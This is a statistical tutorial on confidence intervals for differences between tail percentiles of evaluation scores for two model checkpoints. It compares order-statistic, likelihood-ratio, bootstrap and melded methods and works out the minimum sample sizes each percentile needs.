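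The overlap rule is stricter than a 5% test because interval lengths add directly, whereas independent errors partly cancel. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 1.96 × (SE_b + SE_c) apart, where SE_b and SE_c are the standard errors. A 5% test for independent estimates requires only 1.96 × √(SE_b² + SE_c²). If the standard errors are equal, these distances are 3.92 and 2.77 standard errors, so the overlap rule requires a difference 41% larger. Fitzmaurice and colleagues note that the rule amounts to assuming a correlation of −1 between the estimates, which gives their difference the largest possible standard error.

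Large-sample theory agrees with the exact count. For samples of equal size, Tableman and Hettmansperger's approximation puts the false-alarm rate of disjoint 95% intervals at 0.56%. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* gave a similar rate for means: 95% intervals from log-normal populations overlapped 99.46% of the time, so they were disjoint 0.54% of the time. Intervals with 84% coverage came closest to matching a test at the 5% level.

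Checking whether 84% intervals overlap controls false alarms only if both estimates are about equally uncertain. Suppose the two checkpoints have the same p90, but the baseline's scores lie so close together there that its interval has almost no length. The intervals are then disjoint whenever the candidate's interval misses the common p90, which happens 16% of the time with 84% intervals and 5% of the time with 95% intervals. Two checkpoints can easily have tails of different thickness, so 95% intervals are safer.

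Many pairs of intervals give a test with the same large-sample error rate. Hettmansperger presents three ways of choosing a pair and recommends giving both intervals the same confidence level. Another choice gives Mood's median test, which pools the samples and compares how many scores from each lie above the pooled median. When the samples are the same size, Mood's test uses the same ranks in both, so it matches the equal-confidence choice. Counting how many of the 21 highest scores come from each checkpoint is the same kind of test, with the cutoff moved from the middle of the pooled sample to its upper tail.

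The choices differ when the sample sizes are unequal. Tableman and Hettmansperger later recommended intervals of equal length, after comparing how fast the error probability shrinks as samples grow while the lengths stay fixed. For normal data with one sample seven times as large as the other, equal lengths had no advantage over Mood's choice when the intervals were short, and an advantage of about 12% when the two half-lengths totaled one standard deviation. But equal confidence levels are more practical for checkpoints because, unlike equal lengths, an evaluator can plan for them without assuming that the distributions have the same shape.

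### Exact coverage and guaranteed coverage

Schultzberg and Ankargren, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, compare quantiles of metrics such as buffering time between groups of users in *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022). They write that order-statistic intervals are "not applicable to difference-in-quantiles" because the relation between order statistics and population quantiles does not carry over to differences. They propose a bootstrap method instead.

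A binomial sum gives exact coverage for one checkpoint's quantile, but not for the difference between two. Whether L_c − U_b lies below Δ depends not only on counts of scores but also on how far each endpoint is from its own quantile, and those distances depend on the shapes of the two distributions.

By the proof above, a lower limit on the coverage does carry over to the difference. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) uses the same argument for intervals that remain valid however often the analyst looks at the data. The smallest and largest differences between points in the two intervals bound the difference between the quantiles.

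The actual coverage is often well above this limit, because the difference interval can still cover Δ when one checkpoint's interval misses its true p90. If the candidate's upper end is 0.3 seconds too low but the baseline's lower end is 1 second below its true p90, U_c − L_b is still above Δ. For ranks 83 and 97 with independent samples, the guarantee is 96.5%. If the checkpoints have identical distributions, the test above gives a false alarm 0.08% of the time, so the difference interval covers Δ = 0 in 99.9% of cases. If one checkpoint's p90 is known almost exactly, the difference interval covers Δ as often as the other checkpoint's interval covers its own p90, 98.2% of the time.

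Switzer (1976), in *Confidence procedures for two-sample problems*, found a much larger gap between guaranteed and actual coverage. He compared kneecap measurements from 40 men and 40 women, using bounds that related the two distributions at every percentile at once. Combining two one-sample guarantees gave these bounds a confidence level of about 50%, while a direct two-sample calculation gave 94.5%. Combining guarantees also understates the coverage of an interval for a single percentile, but by far less.

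This caution makes the interval wider and can change the conclusion. Fitzmaurice and colleagues calculate that, for two uncorrelated and approximately normal estimates with equal standard errors, the ordinary 95% interval for the difference is about 38% narrower than the Bonferroni one. In their example, prostate cancer screening rates were 39.2% among older American men with intermediate life expectancy and 30.7% among those with low life expectancy. The ordinary interval for the difference excluded zero, but the Bonferroni interval included it, running from −0.9 to 17.9 percentage points.

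Shorter intervals exist, such as the one in *Likelihood-ratio inference on differences in quantiles* (2024), which needs only four order statistics from each sample. Howard and Ramdas's test, which uses evidence from both samples jointly, typically needed about 25% fewer observations than a comparison of separate intervals, but it was sometimes more conservative than that comparison at extreme quantiles.

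### Which endpoints each claim needs

An evaluator usually wants to support a claim in one direction, and each such claim uses only two of the four endpoints.

| Claim | Condition | Endpoints used |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate is worse | L_c − U_b > 0 | Candidate's lower, baseline's upper |
| The candidate is worse by less than a margin M | U_c − L_b < M | Candidate's upper, baseline's lower |

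Only two endpoints can then cause an error, so the whole 5% can be split between them. For p90 with 100 scores, the miss probabilities at ranks 84 and 96 add up to 4.4%. Using rank 84 for the lower endpoint and rank 96 for the upper one therefore supports either claim with at least 95.6% confidence, however the samples depend on each other.

In the latency example, L_c − U_b is now 5.4 − 6.6 = −1.2 seconds, so the evaluator still cannot claim that the candidate is slower. U_c − L_b is 9.9 − 4.1 = 5.8 seconds, so the candidate would pass if the evaluator had fixed a margin of 6 seconds before seeing the data. It would not pass with a margin of 2 seconds, even though these intervals don't show that it is slower.

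Evaluators who want to make both claims from the same data, for example that the candidate is slower but by less than 6 seconds, need all four endpoints to hold. Ranks 84 and 96 guarantee only 91.1% coverage for both claims together, while ranks 83 and 97 guarantee 96.4%.

A small sample may have no upper endpoint for a high percentile. To show that the candidate is worse, the evaluator needs an upper bound on the baseline. If the baseline sample is too small to provide one, no candidate data can support the claim, however slow the responses are. Using the top of a severity scale as the bound does not help, because no candidate can exceed it. A team that wants to detect regressions therefore needs a large baseline sample. A team that has to justify a release by showing that the candidate is not much worse needs an upper bound on the candidate instead. This requires many candidate scores,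 and extra baseline runs cannot replace them.

Pereira and colleagues use the same two endpoints to decide which of two populations has the higher quantile. Their method searches all pairs of ranks for which one sample's upper endpoint is below the other's lower endpoint, and reports the highest confidence level among them. In gene-expression data from 34 people with schizophrenia and 34 controls, they compared medians for 20,992 probes, and 56 comparisons reached 95% confidence. If no medians differed and each directional claim were wrong 5% of the time, about 2,100 comparisons would have reached that level by chance, so the method was evidently very conservative on these data. The search still weakens the guarantee, as does any choice of ranks made after seeing the scores. An evaluator who needs the guarantee for a release decision should fix the ranks, the direction of the claim and the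 margin before running either checkpoint.

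## Narrower difference intervals and what they assume

In the latency example, subtracting endpoints gave an interval of −2.0 to 7.0 seconds for the change in p90. Several published methods give shorter intervals for a difference between two quantiles by relying on how densely the scores lie near each quantile. The methods differ mainly in where they get that information.

### A likelihood-ratio interval

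Evan Miller, then at the experimentation company Eppo, proposed one such method in *Likelihood-ratio inference on differences in quantiles*. It starts from the same binomial count as the one-sample interval. If exactly i of n scores lie below the true quantile, the quantile is somewhere between Y(i) and Y(i + 1), and this count has probability

h(i) = C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Miller treats h as a likelihood that measures how well each gap between neighboring scores fits as the location of the quantile. For p90 with 100 scores, h is highest at i = 90. It is constant within a gap because moving the quantile inside the gap doesn't change how many scores fall below it.

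With independent samples, the joint likelihood is h(i) × h(j), where i is the baseline's count and j is the candidate's. Now take the hypothesis that Δ equals some value d. The candidate's quantile must then be the baseline's plus d, so choosing a position for one fixes the position of the other. In practice, one subtracts d from every candidate score, slides a single cut point along both sorted lists, and notes the highest joint likelihood. The test statistic compares this with the highest likelihood available without the constraint:

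H = −2 ln [constrained maximum / unconstrained maximum]

If d is the true difference and both samples are large, H approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The 95th percentile of that distribution is 3.84, so the 95% interval consists of every d for which H is below 3.84.

Nobody has to test the values of d one at a time. It is enough to list the pairs of counts that pass the cutoff and find the most extreme differences they allow. For p90 with 100 scores per checkpoint, each count carries a penalty of −2 ln[h(i)/h(90)], and a pair passes if its two penalties add up to less than 3.84:

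| Count | 85 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 2.79 | 1.89 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 2.72 |

The upper limit for Δ needs a high count for the candidate and a low one for the baseline. The pairs that matter are 93 with 85, 94 with 86, and 95 with 88. Since a count of 93 allows the candidate's quantile to lie anywhere up to Y(94), the upper limit is the largest of

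Y_c(94) − Y_b(85), Y_c(95) − Y_b(86) and Y_c(96) − Y_b(88)

where the subscripts stand for candidate and baseline. The lower limit exchanges the roles of the two samples. The formula that Miller prints for the search uses Y(j) where the argument calls for Y(j + 1), so it cuts one rank from each end of the interval. This makes no difference with a million users, but it does with 100 scores.

Here are more of the invented latencies, in seconds:

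| Rank | 83 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Candidate | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.0 |

The three candidates for the upper limit are 4.4, 4.9 and 5.3 seconds, and the interval runs from −0.5 to 5.3 seconds. It is about a third shorter than the subtracted interval.

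The search adapts to the densities of the scores without estimating them. The candidate's scores are farther apart than the baseline's, so the largest difference came from the pair that moves the candidate's quantile up the most. Miller reports that the search was conservative in simulations and suggests this is because it takes the most extreme of many pairs, as in a multiple-comparisons problem. The paper describes these simulations only in words, without a table of coverages or a list of the distributions, sample sizes or percentiles used.

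### What the search guarantees in a finite sample

The chi-squared cutoff is a large-sample approximation, but the binomial distribution also gives an exact lower limit on the search's coverage. Let K_b and K_c be the true counts, the numbers of scores at or below each checkpoint's true quantile. Each quantile lies between Y(K) and Y(K + 1), so Δ lies between

Y_c(K_c) − Y_b(K_b + 1) and Y_c(K_c + 1) − Y_b(K_b)

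If the pair of true counts passes the search's cutoff, the interval extends at least this far in both directions, so it contains Δ. The interval's coverage is therefore at least the probability that this pair passes the cutoff, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. For p90 with 100 scores per checkpoint, this probability is 84.8%.

The guarantee falls short of 95% because both true counts vary freely. Their combined penalty approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose 95th percentile is 5.99. Raising the cutoff to 5.99 lifts the guarantee to 95.1% in this case, by an exact binomial sum. The upper limit for Δ is then the largest of

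Y_c(94) − Y_b(83), Y_c(95) − Y_b(84), Y_c(96) − Y_b(85) and Y_c(97) − Y_b(87)

None of these can exceed Y_c(97) − Y_b(83), the upper limit from subtracting endpoints. Likewise, none at the lower end can fall below the subtracted lower limit, so this interval always lies inside the subtracted one. For the latencies, it runs from −1.2 to 6.6 seconds, a length of 7.8 seconds compared with 9.0 for the subtracted interval. When the samples are large and the two quantiles are equally uncertain, it is about 23% shorter than a subtracted interval with the same guarantee.

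The narrower interval requires independent samples, because the calculation multiplies the probabilities of the two counts. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, its 95.1% coverage no longer holds, but subtracting the endpoints at ranks 83 and 97 still guarantees at least 96.4% coverage.

### The shortcut with four scores per checkpoint

In large samples the accepted pairs fill an ellipse centered on the expected counts. Miller avoids searching its edge by assuming that each distribution function F is a straight line within the ellipse. The slope m of that line is the density of the scores. Calculus then gives the point on the edge with the largest difference. With slopes m_b and m_c and sample sizes n_b and n_c, the baseline's ranks are

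n_b q ± 1.96 √[ n_b n_c q(1 − q) / (n_c + n_b m_b²/m_c²) ]

and the candidate's follow from exchanging the labels. As with endpoint subtraction, the interval pairs each checkpoint's lower score with the other's upper score. (The last formula in the paper uses one sample's ranks for both, which is correct only when the two sets of ranks coincide.)

If the slopes are equal, they cancel. For p90 with 100 scores per checkpoint, the ranks are 90 ± 1.96 × √4.5, or 85.8 and 94.2, which round to 86 and 94. The latency interval becomes −0.2 to 4.3 seconds, half as long as the one found by subtraction.

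If the slopes are unequal, the evaluator adjusts the ranks in a second round. They estimate each checkpoint's slope by dividing the share of scores between its first-round ranks by the distance between the scores at those ranks. The estimated slopes are 0.08/1.7 = 0.047 per second for the baseline and 0.08/2.8 = 0.029 per second for the candidate. The new ranks are 87 and 93 for the baseline and 85 and 95 for the candidate, and the new interval for the difference is −0.1 to 4.8 seconds.

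Estimating a slope this way means estimating the density f from a window of scores. *IDEAL Inference on Conditional Quantiles via Interpolated Duals of Exact Analytic L-statistics* (Kaplan, 2012) estimates the reciprocal, 1/f, by dividing the distance between two order statistics by the difference between their levels. This estimate converges to the true value only if the window shrinks while the number of scores inside it keeps growing. There are only eight gaps between ranks 86 and 94, so even if the two checkpoints have the same constant density across the window, their estimated slopes will differ by more than a factor of two in about 18% of comparisons.

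An error in the slope ratio, in either direction, makes the interval too short in large samples. The correct ratio corresponds to the point on the ellipse with the largest difference, so any other ratio gives a smaller difference. A moderate error lowers coverage only slightly. If the slopes are equal and the estimated ratio is off by a factor of two, coverage falls from 95% to 93.7%.

Wrongly assuming equal slopes can cost much more. Suppose the baseline's latencies are packed so tightly around p90 that Y_b(86) and Y_b(94) are both practically equal to Q_b. The equal-slopes interval is then

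[Y_c(86) − Q_b, Y_c(94) − Q_b]

and it contains Δ exactly when the candidate's own quantile lies between Y_c(86) and Y_c(94). This requires the candidate's count K_c to be between 86 and 93. With 100 scores at q = 0.9,

P(K_c ≤ 93) − P(K_c ≤ 85) = 88.3% − 7.3% = 81.0%

The nominal 95% interval fails to contain the true change in nearly one comparison in five. In 11.7% of comparisons the true change lies above the interval, so the evaluator understates the regression. Replacing a filter that has very steady response times with an erratic one would be close to this case.

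At p99 with 100 scores, the equal-slopes formula gives ranks of 97.6 and 100.4, but the highest rank is 100. Software that rounds these to 98 and 100 will still print an interval. If the other checkpoint's p99 were known almost exactly, that interval would cover Δ only 55% of the time, because the true p99 exceeds all 100 scores with probability 37%. The search handles this case properly if it uses Y(j + 1), because a count of 100 easily passes the cutoff and the upper limit is then infinite. The formula as printed stops at the largest score, so the problem doesn't show in the result.

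### Why the best ranks depend on both densities

Independent errors partly cancel, so an interval for Δ can allow a smaller margin of error for each checkpoint than endpoint subtraction does. The best way to divide the margin between the checkpoints depends on which one contributes more of the error. With equal sample sizes, the standard errors are inversely proportional to the densities. The next table gives the best ranks for p90 with 100 scores and the large-sample coverage of two fixed choices: the equal-slopes ranks and the endpoints of two 95% intervals.

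| Ratio of standard errors | Best ranks, denser tail | Best ranks, sparser tail | Coverage, equal-slopes ranks | Coverage, two 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8 and 94.2 | 85.8 and 94.2 | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 87.4 and 92.6 | 84.7 and 95.3 | 93.7% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 88.1 and 91.9 | 84.4 and 95.6 | 92.0% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 89.4 and 90.6 | 84.1 and 95.9 | 87.1% | 96.8% |
| No limit | 90 and 90 | 84.1 and 95.9 | 83.4% | 95.0% |

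A method that fixes one pair of ranks per checkpoint without information about the densities needs adequate coverage in every row. In the last row, the difference interval has only the coverage of the one-sample interval for the checkpoint with the sparser tail. Since that could be either checkpoint, both need ranks near 84 and 96. Those ranks make the interval 41% longer than necessary in the first row. Ranks of 86 and 94 avoid this extra length, but their coverage is too low in every other row.

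In large samples, the search with a cutoff of 5.99 gives an interval about 25% longer than the best one in every row, because it adapts to the densities but keeps a wider margin.

*Inference on Nonlinear Counterfactual Functionals under a Multiplicative IV Model* (2025) offers another remedy for conservative subtraction, adapted from Berger and Boos (1994). The analyst first builds a high-confidence interval for one quantile, then tests each possible difference while allowing for every value in that interval. If the second step uses only the other sample's order-statistic interval, the result is endpoint subtraction with the miss probability split unevenly. An evaluator who expects beforehand that the candidate's tail will be much sparser could allow, say, a 4.5% miss probability for the candidate and 0.5% for the baseline. The guarantee still holds, but the interval is shorter only if the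 evaluator is right about the tails.

### Combining standard errors or limits

Price and Bonett's interval for a difference in medians is the usual plus-or-minus interval, with the two variances added. According to *Interval estimators for ratios of independent quantiles and interquantile ranges* (Arachchige, Cairns and Prendergast, 2018), it obtains each variance by taking two order statistics about √n ranks on either side of the median and converting the distance between them into a standard error, using the binomial probability for those ranks. This too is a density estimate. With 100 scores, the window reaches ten ranks each way, which is harmless around the median, but around p90 it would extend past the largest score.

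Arachchige and colleagues extend the approach to ratios of any two quantiles, using the general variance formula with the density in the denominator. They report excellent coverage in simulations, including for heavily skewed distributions. The method still requires a usable density estimate at the chosen percentile, and 100 scores may not provide one at p95 or above.

The plus-or-minus form also forces the interval to be symmetric around the estimate, although the sampling error of a tail percentile usually extends further upward. Donner and Zou's 2008 method corrects this by using the one-sample limits directly. With sample quantiles Q̂ and limits L and U, Miller gives it as

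lower limit: (Q̂_c − Q̂_b) − √[(Q̂_c − L_c)² + (U_b − Q̂_b)²]

upper limit: (Q̂_c − Q̂_b) + √[(U_c − Q̂_c)² + (Q̂_b − L_b)²]

Endpoint subtraction adds the same distances, whereas Donner and Zou combine them the way independent standard errors combine. With ranks 84 and 96, the latency interval runs from −0.3 to 5.0 seconds.

The method needs no explicit slope, and it works in the case where the shortcut's coverage fell to 81%. If the baseline's quantile is known almost exactly, the distances from its estimate to its interval limits are nearly zero. That leaves the candidate's own interval, which has 95.6% coverage. However, Miller reports that Donner–Zou intervals contained the true value too rarely in simulations, again without giving figures.

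### Melding and the bootstrap

Fay, Proschan and Brittain's melded intervals, published in 2015, use one-sample limits at every confidence level instead of only at 95%. The computer picks a random level for each sample, takes the limits at those levels and subtracts one from the other. After many repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences form the interval. According to Fay's documentation, the version that compares medians allows ties and does not assume that one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. For discrete data, the method needs a separate set of limits for each end of the interval (R Project documentation).

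If B is a binomial draw with n trials and probability q, then for ranked scores, Y(B + 1) is a one-sample upper limit at a random level and Y(B) is a lower limit. The upper end of the melded interval for Δ is therefore the 97.5th percentile of Y_c(B_c + 1) − Y_b(B_b).

The method that Schultzberg and Ankargren developed at Spotify is nearly the same. With their definition of a sample quantile, the quantile of each bootstrap resample is always one of the original scores, so only its rank matters. They conjecture that this rank is approximately binomial with n + 1 trials and probability q, and support this with simulations for sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. Instead of resampling, the computer draws a rank for each checkpoint from this distribution, subtracts the scores at those ranks, and repeats this many times. Percentiles of the differences give the interval. For two samples of 1,000,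 the median computing time fell from 1.8 seconds to 2.2 milliseconds.

A binomial draw with n + 1 trials equals a draw with n trials plus either 0 or 1. The bootstrap's rank therefore lies at or between the two ranks that melding uses, so the bootstrap interval fits inside the melded one, apart from simulation noise. If the melded interval's coverage falls below the nominal level, the bootstrap interval's coverage falls at least as far below it.

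The coverage of melded intervals can fall below the nominal level, as Frey and Zhang (2023) report in *Melded Confidence Intervals Do Not Provide Guaranteed Coverage*. This happens because melding relies on errors in the two samples cancelling, and for some pairs of distributions they do not.

Schultzberg and Ankargren tested the bootstrap on 10,000 simulated comparisons at each of four quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the median. Each group had 100,000 values from the same normal distribution, and coverage was between 94.9% and 95.3%. Even at the 1st percentile, which by symmetry is as hard to estimate as the 99th, about 1,000 values per group lay beyond the quantile. An evaluator with 100 scores has about one score above p99, so these results are weak evidence about coverage in that case.

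In theory, the bootstrap's validity also depends on the number of scores beyond the quantile. *Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects* (Zhang, 2018) studies differences between quantiles near the end of a distribution, with the comparison of two randomized groups as a special case. The standard bootstrap is valid if the expected number of observations beyond the quantile grows with the sample. If this number stays fixed, Zhang proves that the bootstrap does not control its error rate, and in simulations its coverage was up to 18 percentage points too low. With so few scores beyond the quantile, the Spotify method can also draw ranks that don't exist. At p99 with 100 scores, 36% of its rank draws equal 101, so the software has to substitute the largest score.

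### Interpolated ranks for two samples

The one-sample method that Goldman and Kaplan analyzed, with interpolated ranks as endpoints, also has a two-sample version. In *Non‐parametric inference on (conditional) quantile differences and interquantile ranges, using L‐statistics*, Goldman and Kaplan (2018) use a Dirichlet distribution, rather than a normal approximation, to choose the ranks. The Dirichlet distribution exactly describes the gaps between ordered uniform draws. The L-statistics in the title are weighted averages of order statistics, here of two neighboring ones. In their simulations, the intervals were robustly accurate and short compared with existing methods.

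Coverage is less accurate for a difference than for a single quantile. According to *IDEAL Quantile Inference via Interpolated Duals of Exact Analytic L-statistics* (Kaplan and Goldman, 2013), the coverage error of a two-sided interval shrinks like n^(−2/3) for a difference, compared with n^(−1) for one sample. The rate returns to n^(−1) if the two distributions are identical. This is what we would expect if the unknown density ratio causes the extra error, since identical distributions have a ratio of one.

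The coverage error of a one-sided limit shrinks more slowly, like n^(−1/2). At n = 100 the three expressions equal 0.046, 0.01 and 0.1, each multiplied by an unknown constant. The slow one-sided rate is a problem for release checks, which usually depend on one end of the interval. A two-sided interval can have nearly correct total coverage even if one end misses too often, because the other end may miss too rarely.

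### All the methods at a gap in the scores

Coverage figures from smooth distributions may not hold for evaluation data with gaps. Suppose the two checkpoints are versions of the two-stage security filter in *Gate AI*, and the baseline sends slightly less than 10% of requests to the slow stage while the candidate sends slightly more. The true p90 is then roughly 60 milliseconds for the baseline and 570 for the candidate, although the two filters are almost identical. An interval whose upper limit is below the true change understates the slowdown, and this should happen at most 2.5% of the time for a 95% interval with equal tails.

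With 100 independent requests per filter, the number of quick requests in each sample is binomial, so the error rates can be calculated from binomial sums. The table lists them next to the intervals for the earlier latency example. Melding and the bootstrap need the full list of scores, so they have no entry there.

| Method | Latency interval, seconds | Upper limit too low at the gap |
|---|---|---|
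| Endpoint subtraction, ranks 83 and 97 | −2.0 to 7.0 | 1.8% |
| Likelihood search, cutoff 5.99 | −1.2 to 6.6 | 2.1% |
| Likelihood search, cutoff 3.84 | −0.5 to 5.3 | 7.0% |
| Melding | – | 8.3% |
| Spotify's bootstrap | – | 12.1% |
| Shortcut with equal slopes | −0.2 to 4.3 | 18.1% |
| Donner–Zou, ranks 84 and 96 | −0.3 to 5.0 | 26.5% |

Donner and Zou's method does worst here, although it worked well for the tightly packed baseline. In 24% of comparisons, the candidate's sample p90 falls in the quick group and the baseline's in the slow group, which makes the estimated difference one gap in the wrong direction. The correction adds at most √2 gaps, so the upper limit is at most 0.41 gaps, below the true difference of one gap.

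This pair of distributions is deliberately unfavorable, and p90 rarely falls exactly on a gap. But severity scores often cluster at a few values, and an evaluator with 100 scores can't rule out a gap near the percentile. If the samples are independent, the search with the higher cutoff gives the shortest interval in the table that keeps its guarantee. Only endpoint subtraction keeps its guarantee if both checkpoints answered the same prompts.

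## How many evaluation items each percentile needs

Most of the examples so far used p90 with 100 scores, which include enough high scores to set both ends of every interval. At p99, 100 scores are too few to set an upper end.

### The smallest sample that gives an upper bound

If no scores tie, each of n independent scores falls below the true q-quantile with probability q, so all of them do with probability qⁿ. Even the sample maximum is then too low to be an upper bound. For p95 with 20 scores, the probability of this is 36%.

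No other distribution-free rule can avoid this. Suppose that just under a share q of responses score below 20 and the rest all score H, so that the true quantile is H. With probability close to qⁿ, the sample contains only low scores and no information about H. Any finite bound computed from those scores will be too low if H is large enough. A finite upper bound with 95% confidence therefore requires qⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

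n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln q

A one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on p95 needs 59 scores, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4. A two-sided 95% interval with equal tails allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, so it needs 72 scores (ln 0.025 / ln 0.95 = 71.9). For a 95% interval on the difference between two independent samples, each checkpoint's interval needs 97.47% coverage. That leaves 1.27% per tail, so each checkpoint needs 86 scores (ln 0.0127 / ln 0.95 = 85.2).

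| Goal | p90 | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 95% upper bound, one checkpoint | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| Two-sided 95% interval with equal tails, one checkpoint | 36 | 72 | 368 |
| 95% difference interval with equal tails, each checkpoint | 42 | 86 | 435 |

If the two samples may depend on each other, each confidence interval can have at most a 1.25% error probability in each tail. This raises the minimum for the 99th percentile from 435 items to 437 and leaves the minimums for the 90th and 95th percentiles at 42 and 86.

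In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Lehmann and Paromau (2025) give 29, 59 and 299 as the minimums for two-sided intervals. Their condition is qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which allows nearly all the error to fall on one side. With 59 scores, the true p95 lies above the interval 4.8% of the time and almost never below it, so the interval's upper limit is no better than a one-sided bound. They study how accuracy varies across repeated training runs and conclude that 10 to 25 runs allow useful inference. By their condition, 25 runs are enough for a 95% interval for p75, which needs 11, but not for p90.

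Software may still return a bound when the sample is too small for the requested confidence. According to SigmaZone's *Nonparametric Method*, the documentation of a statistics package, the program returns the sample maximum and reports the lower confidence it attains. For p95 with 25 scores, that confidence is 72%. If an evaluator copies only the bound into a table, readers can't tell that its confidence is lower than requested.

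With 50 severity scores on a scale of 0 to 100, the only valid upper limit for p95 at 95% confidence is 100, the top of the scale. If the lower limits are 40 for the baseline and 45 for the candidate, the interval for the difference (candidate minus baseline) runs from 45 − 100 = −55 to 100 − 40 = 60. The upper limit would still be 60 if every candidate response had scored zero.

Scores can also reach their maximum even when there are enough prompts to bound p99. Entesari and Fazlyab used 700 prompts, more than the bound requires, and scored harm as a probability, which cannot exceed 1. After ordinary fine-tuning on math data mixed with harmful examples, their smaller Qwen model had a sample p99 of 1.000. The upper bound on p99 is then also 1.000, and more prompts would not lower it unless the first 700 happened to be unusually harmful.

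### A bound that exists can still be far too high

Nuclear engineers often run a slow simulation exactly 59 times, the minimum sample, and take the largest output as a bound on p95. Pál and Makai (2005) criticize this practice in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*. In their simulation of 1,000 samples of 58 values, the largest value ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, while the true p95 was 27.7. Lee, at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, found that the bound from the largest output fluctuates by as much as the uncertainty it is supposed to measure. Lee recommends using an output ranked below even the second-largest.

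*Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) notes that using a lower-ranked score gives a steadier bound but needs a larger sample. For p95, according to OpenTURNS, samples of 59 to 92 scores use the largest score as the bound, and samples of 93 or more can use the second largest. Within the first range, extra scores increase the confidence but can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged, so an evaluator with 80 items typically gets a higher bound than one with 59.

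How far the bound overshoots depends on the tail. The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of scores above y is (c/y)^α, where c is a constant and the tail index α is smaller for heavier tails. The heavy-tailed example used so far, with a share of 1/y² above y, has index 2. With index 1 and c = 1, the share is 1/y, so p90 is 10, p95 is 20 and p99 is 100. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) points out that the formula for high quantiles keeps the same form if the distribution is Pareto only beyond some cutoff, so scores below it can follow any distribution.

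The next table gives the minimum sample size for a one-sided 95% bound at four ranks. The last two columns show the median bound on p95 divided by the true p95.

| Score used as the bound | p90 | p95 | p99 | Overshoot at p95, index 1 | Overshoot at p95, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 29 | 59 | 299 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Second largest | 46 | 93 | 473 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Third largest | 61 | 124 | 628 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
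| Fifth largest | 89 | 181 | 913 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

(The table in Pál and Makai's earlier paper has some sizes one lower, because they rounded to the nearest whole number or down.)

The same ranks overshoot the true percentile by much less when the tail is light. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the method on a standard normal distribution, whose p95 is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. At the minimum sample size of 59, the largest value gave an estimate of 2.31, which is about two-thirds of a standard deviation too high. At the next sample size, 93, the second largest value gave 2.12, which is about half a standard deviation too high.

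### Which checkpoint needs the larger sample

To show that the candidate is worse, the evaluator needs an upper bound on the baseline but only a lower bound on the candidate. The candidate's lowest score is a valid lower bound unless all n of its scores lie above the true quantile, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For p95 with two scores, this is 0.25%. If each bound may be wrong 2.5% of the time, 72 baseline scores and two candidate scores are enough for a valid test, which concludes that the candidate is worse if both of its scores exceed all 72 baseline scores. The test would rarely detect anything, but its error guarantee holds. To show that the candidate is not much worse, the requirements swap, and the candidate needs the 72 scores.

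Since the lower bound is so cheap, it doesn't need half of the allowed error. Giving 4.5% to the upper bound and 0.5% to the lower one reduces the minimum for the upper bound:

| Split of the 5% error (upper bound / lower bound) | p90 | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% / 2.5% | 36 | 72 | 368 |
| 4.5% / 0.5% | 30 | 61 | 309 |

At p99 this saves 59 items on one checkpoint. The other checkpoint still needs only two or three scores for its bound to exist.

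Uneven splits also help when the sample is above the minimum, because ranks are whole numbers and an even split can leave much of the allowed error unused. For p95 with 100 scores per checkpoint, an even split allows each bound a 2.5% chance of missing. The candidate's lower bound is then Y(90), which misses 1.1% of the time, and the baseline's upper bound is the maximum, which misses 0.6% of the time. The total is 1.7%, well below the allowed 5%. Replacing the maximum with the second-largest score, Y(99), raises the baseline's miss probability to 3.7% and the total to 4.9%, without changing the candidate's bound. In a Pareto tail with index 1, where the true p95 is 20, this lowers the baseline's typical upper bound from about 145 to about 60. The total error stays within 5% as long as the evaluator fixes the split in advance.

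### How large a change the interval can detect

Suppose both checkpoints have Pareto tails with index 1, and the candidate's scores are the baseline's multiplied by some factor. The evaluator detects the change if the candidate's confidence interval lies entirely above the baseline's. How large must the factor be for the evaluator to detect the change half the time?

For p90 with 100 scores, the endpoints of the difference interval are the scores at ranks 83 and 97. On average, 18/101 of the population lies above Y(83) and 4/101 lies above Y(97). With a tail index of 1, a score is inversely proportional to the share above it, so if the checkpoints do not differ, the upper endpoint is typically about 18/4 = 4.5 times the lower one. This ratio has a skewed distribution with a median of about 4.8, so the candidate's p90 must be nearly five times the baseline's for the evaluator to have an even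 chance of detecting the difference.

The factors for index 2 are the square roots of those for index 1. This follows from how *There is a VaR beyond usual approximations* (2013) simulates Pareto values, which is to raise a uniform random number to the power −1/α. The table also includes a light-tailed case, where severity scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the candidate's scores are all higher by the same amount.

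| Scores per checkpoint | Ranks | Index 1 | Index 2 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 and 97 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.14 |
| 400 | 346 and 374 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
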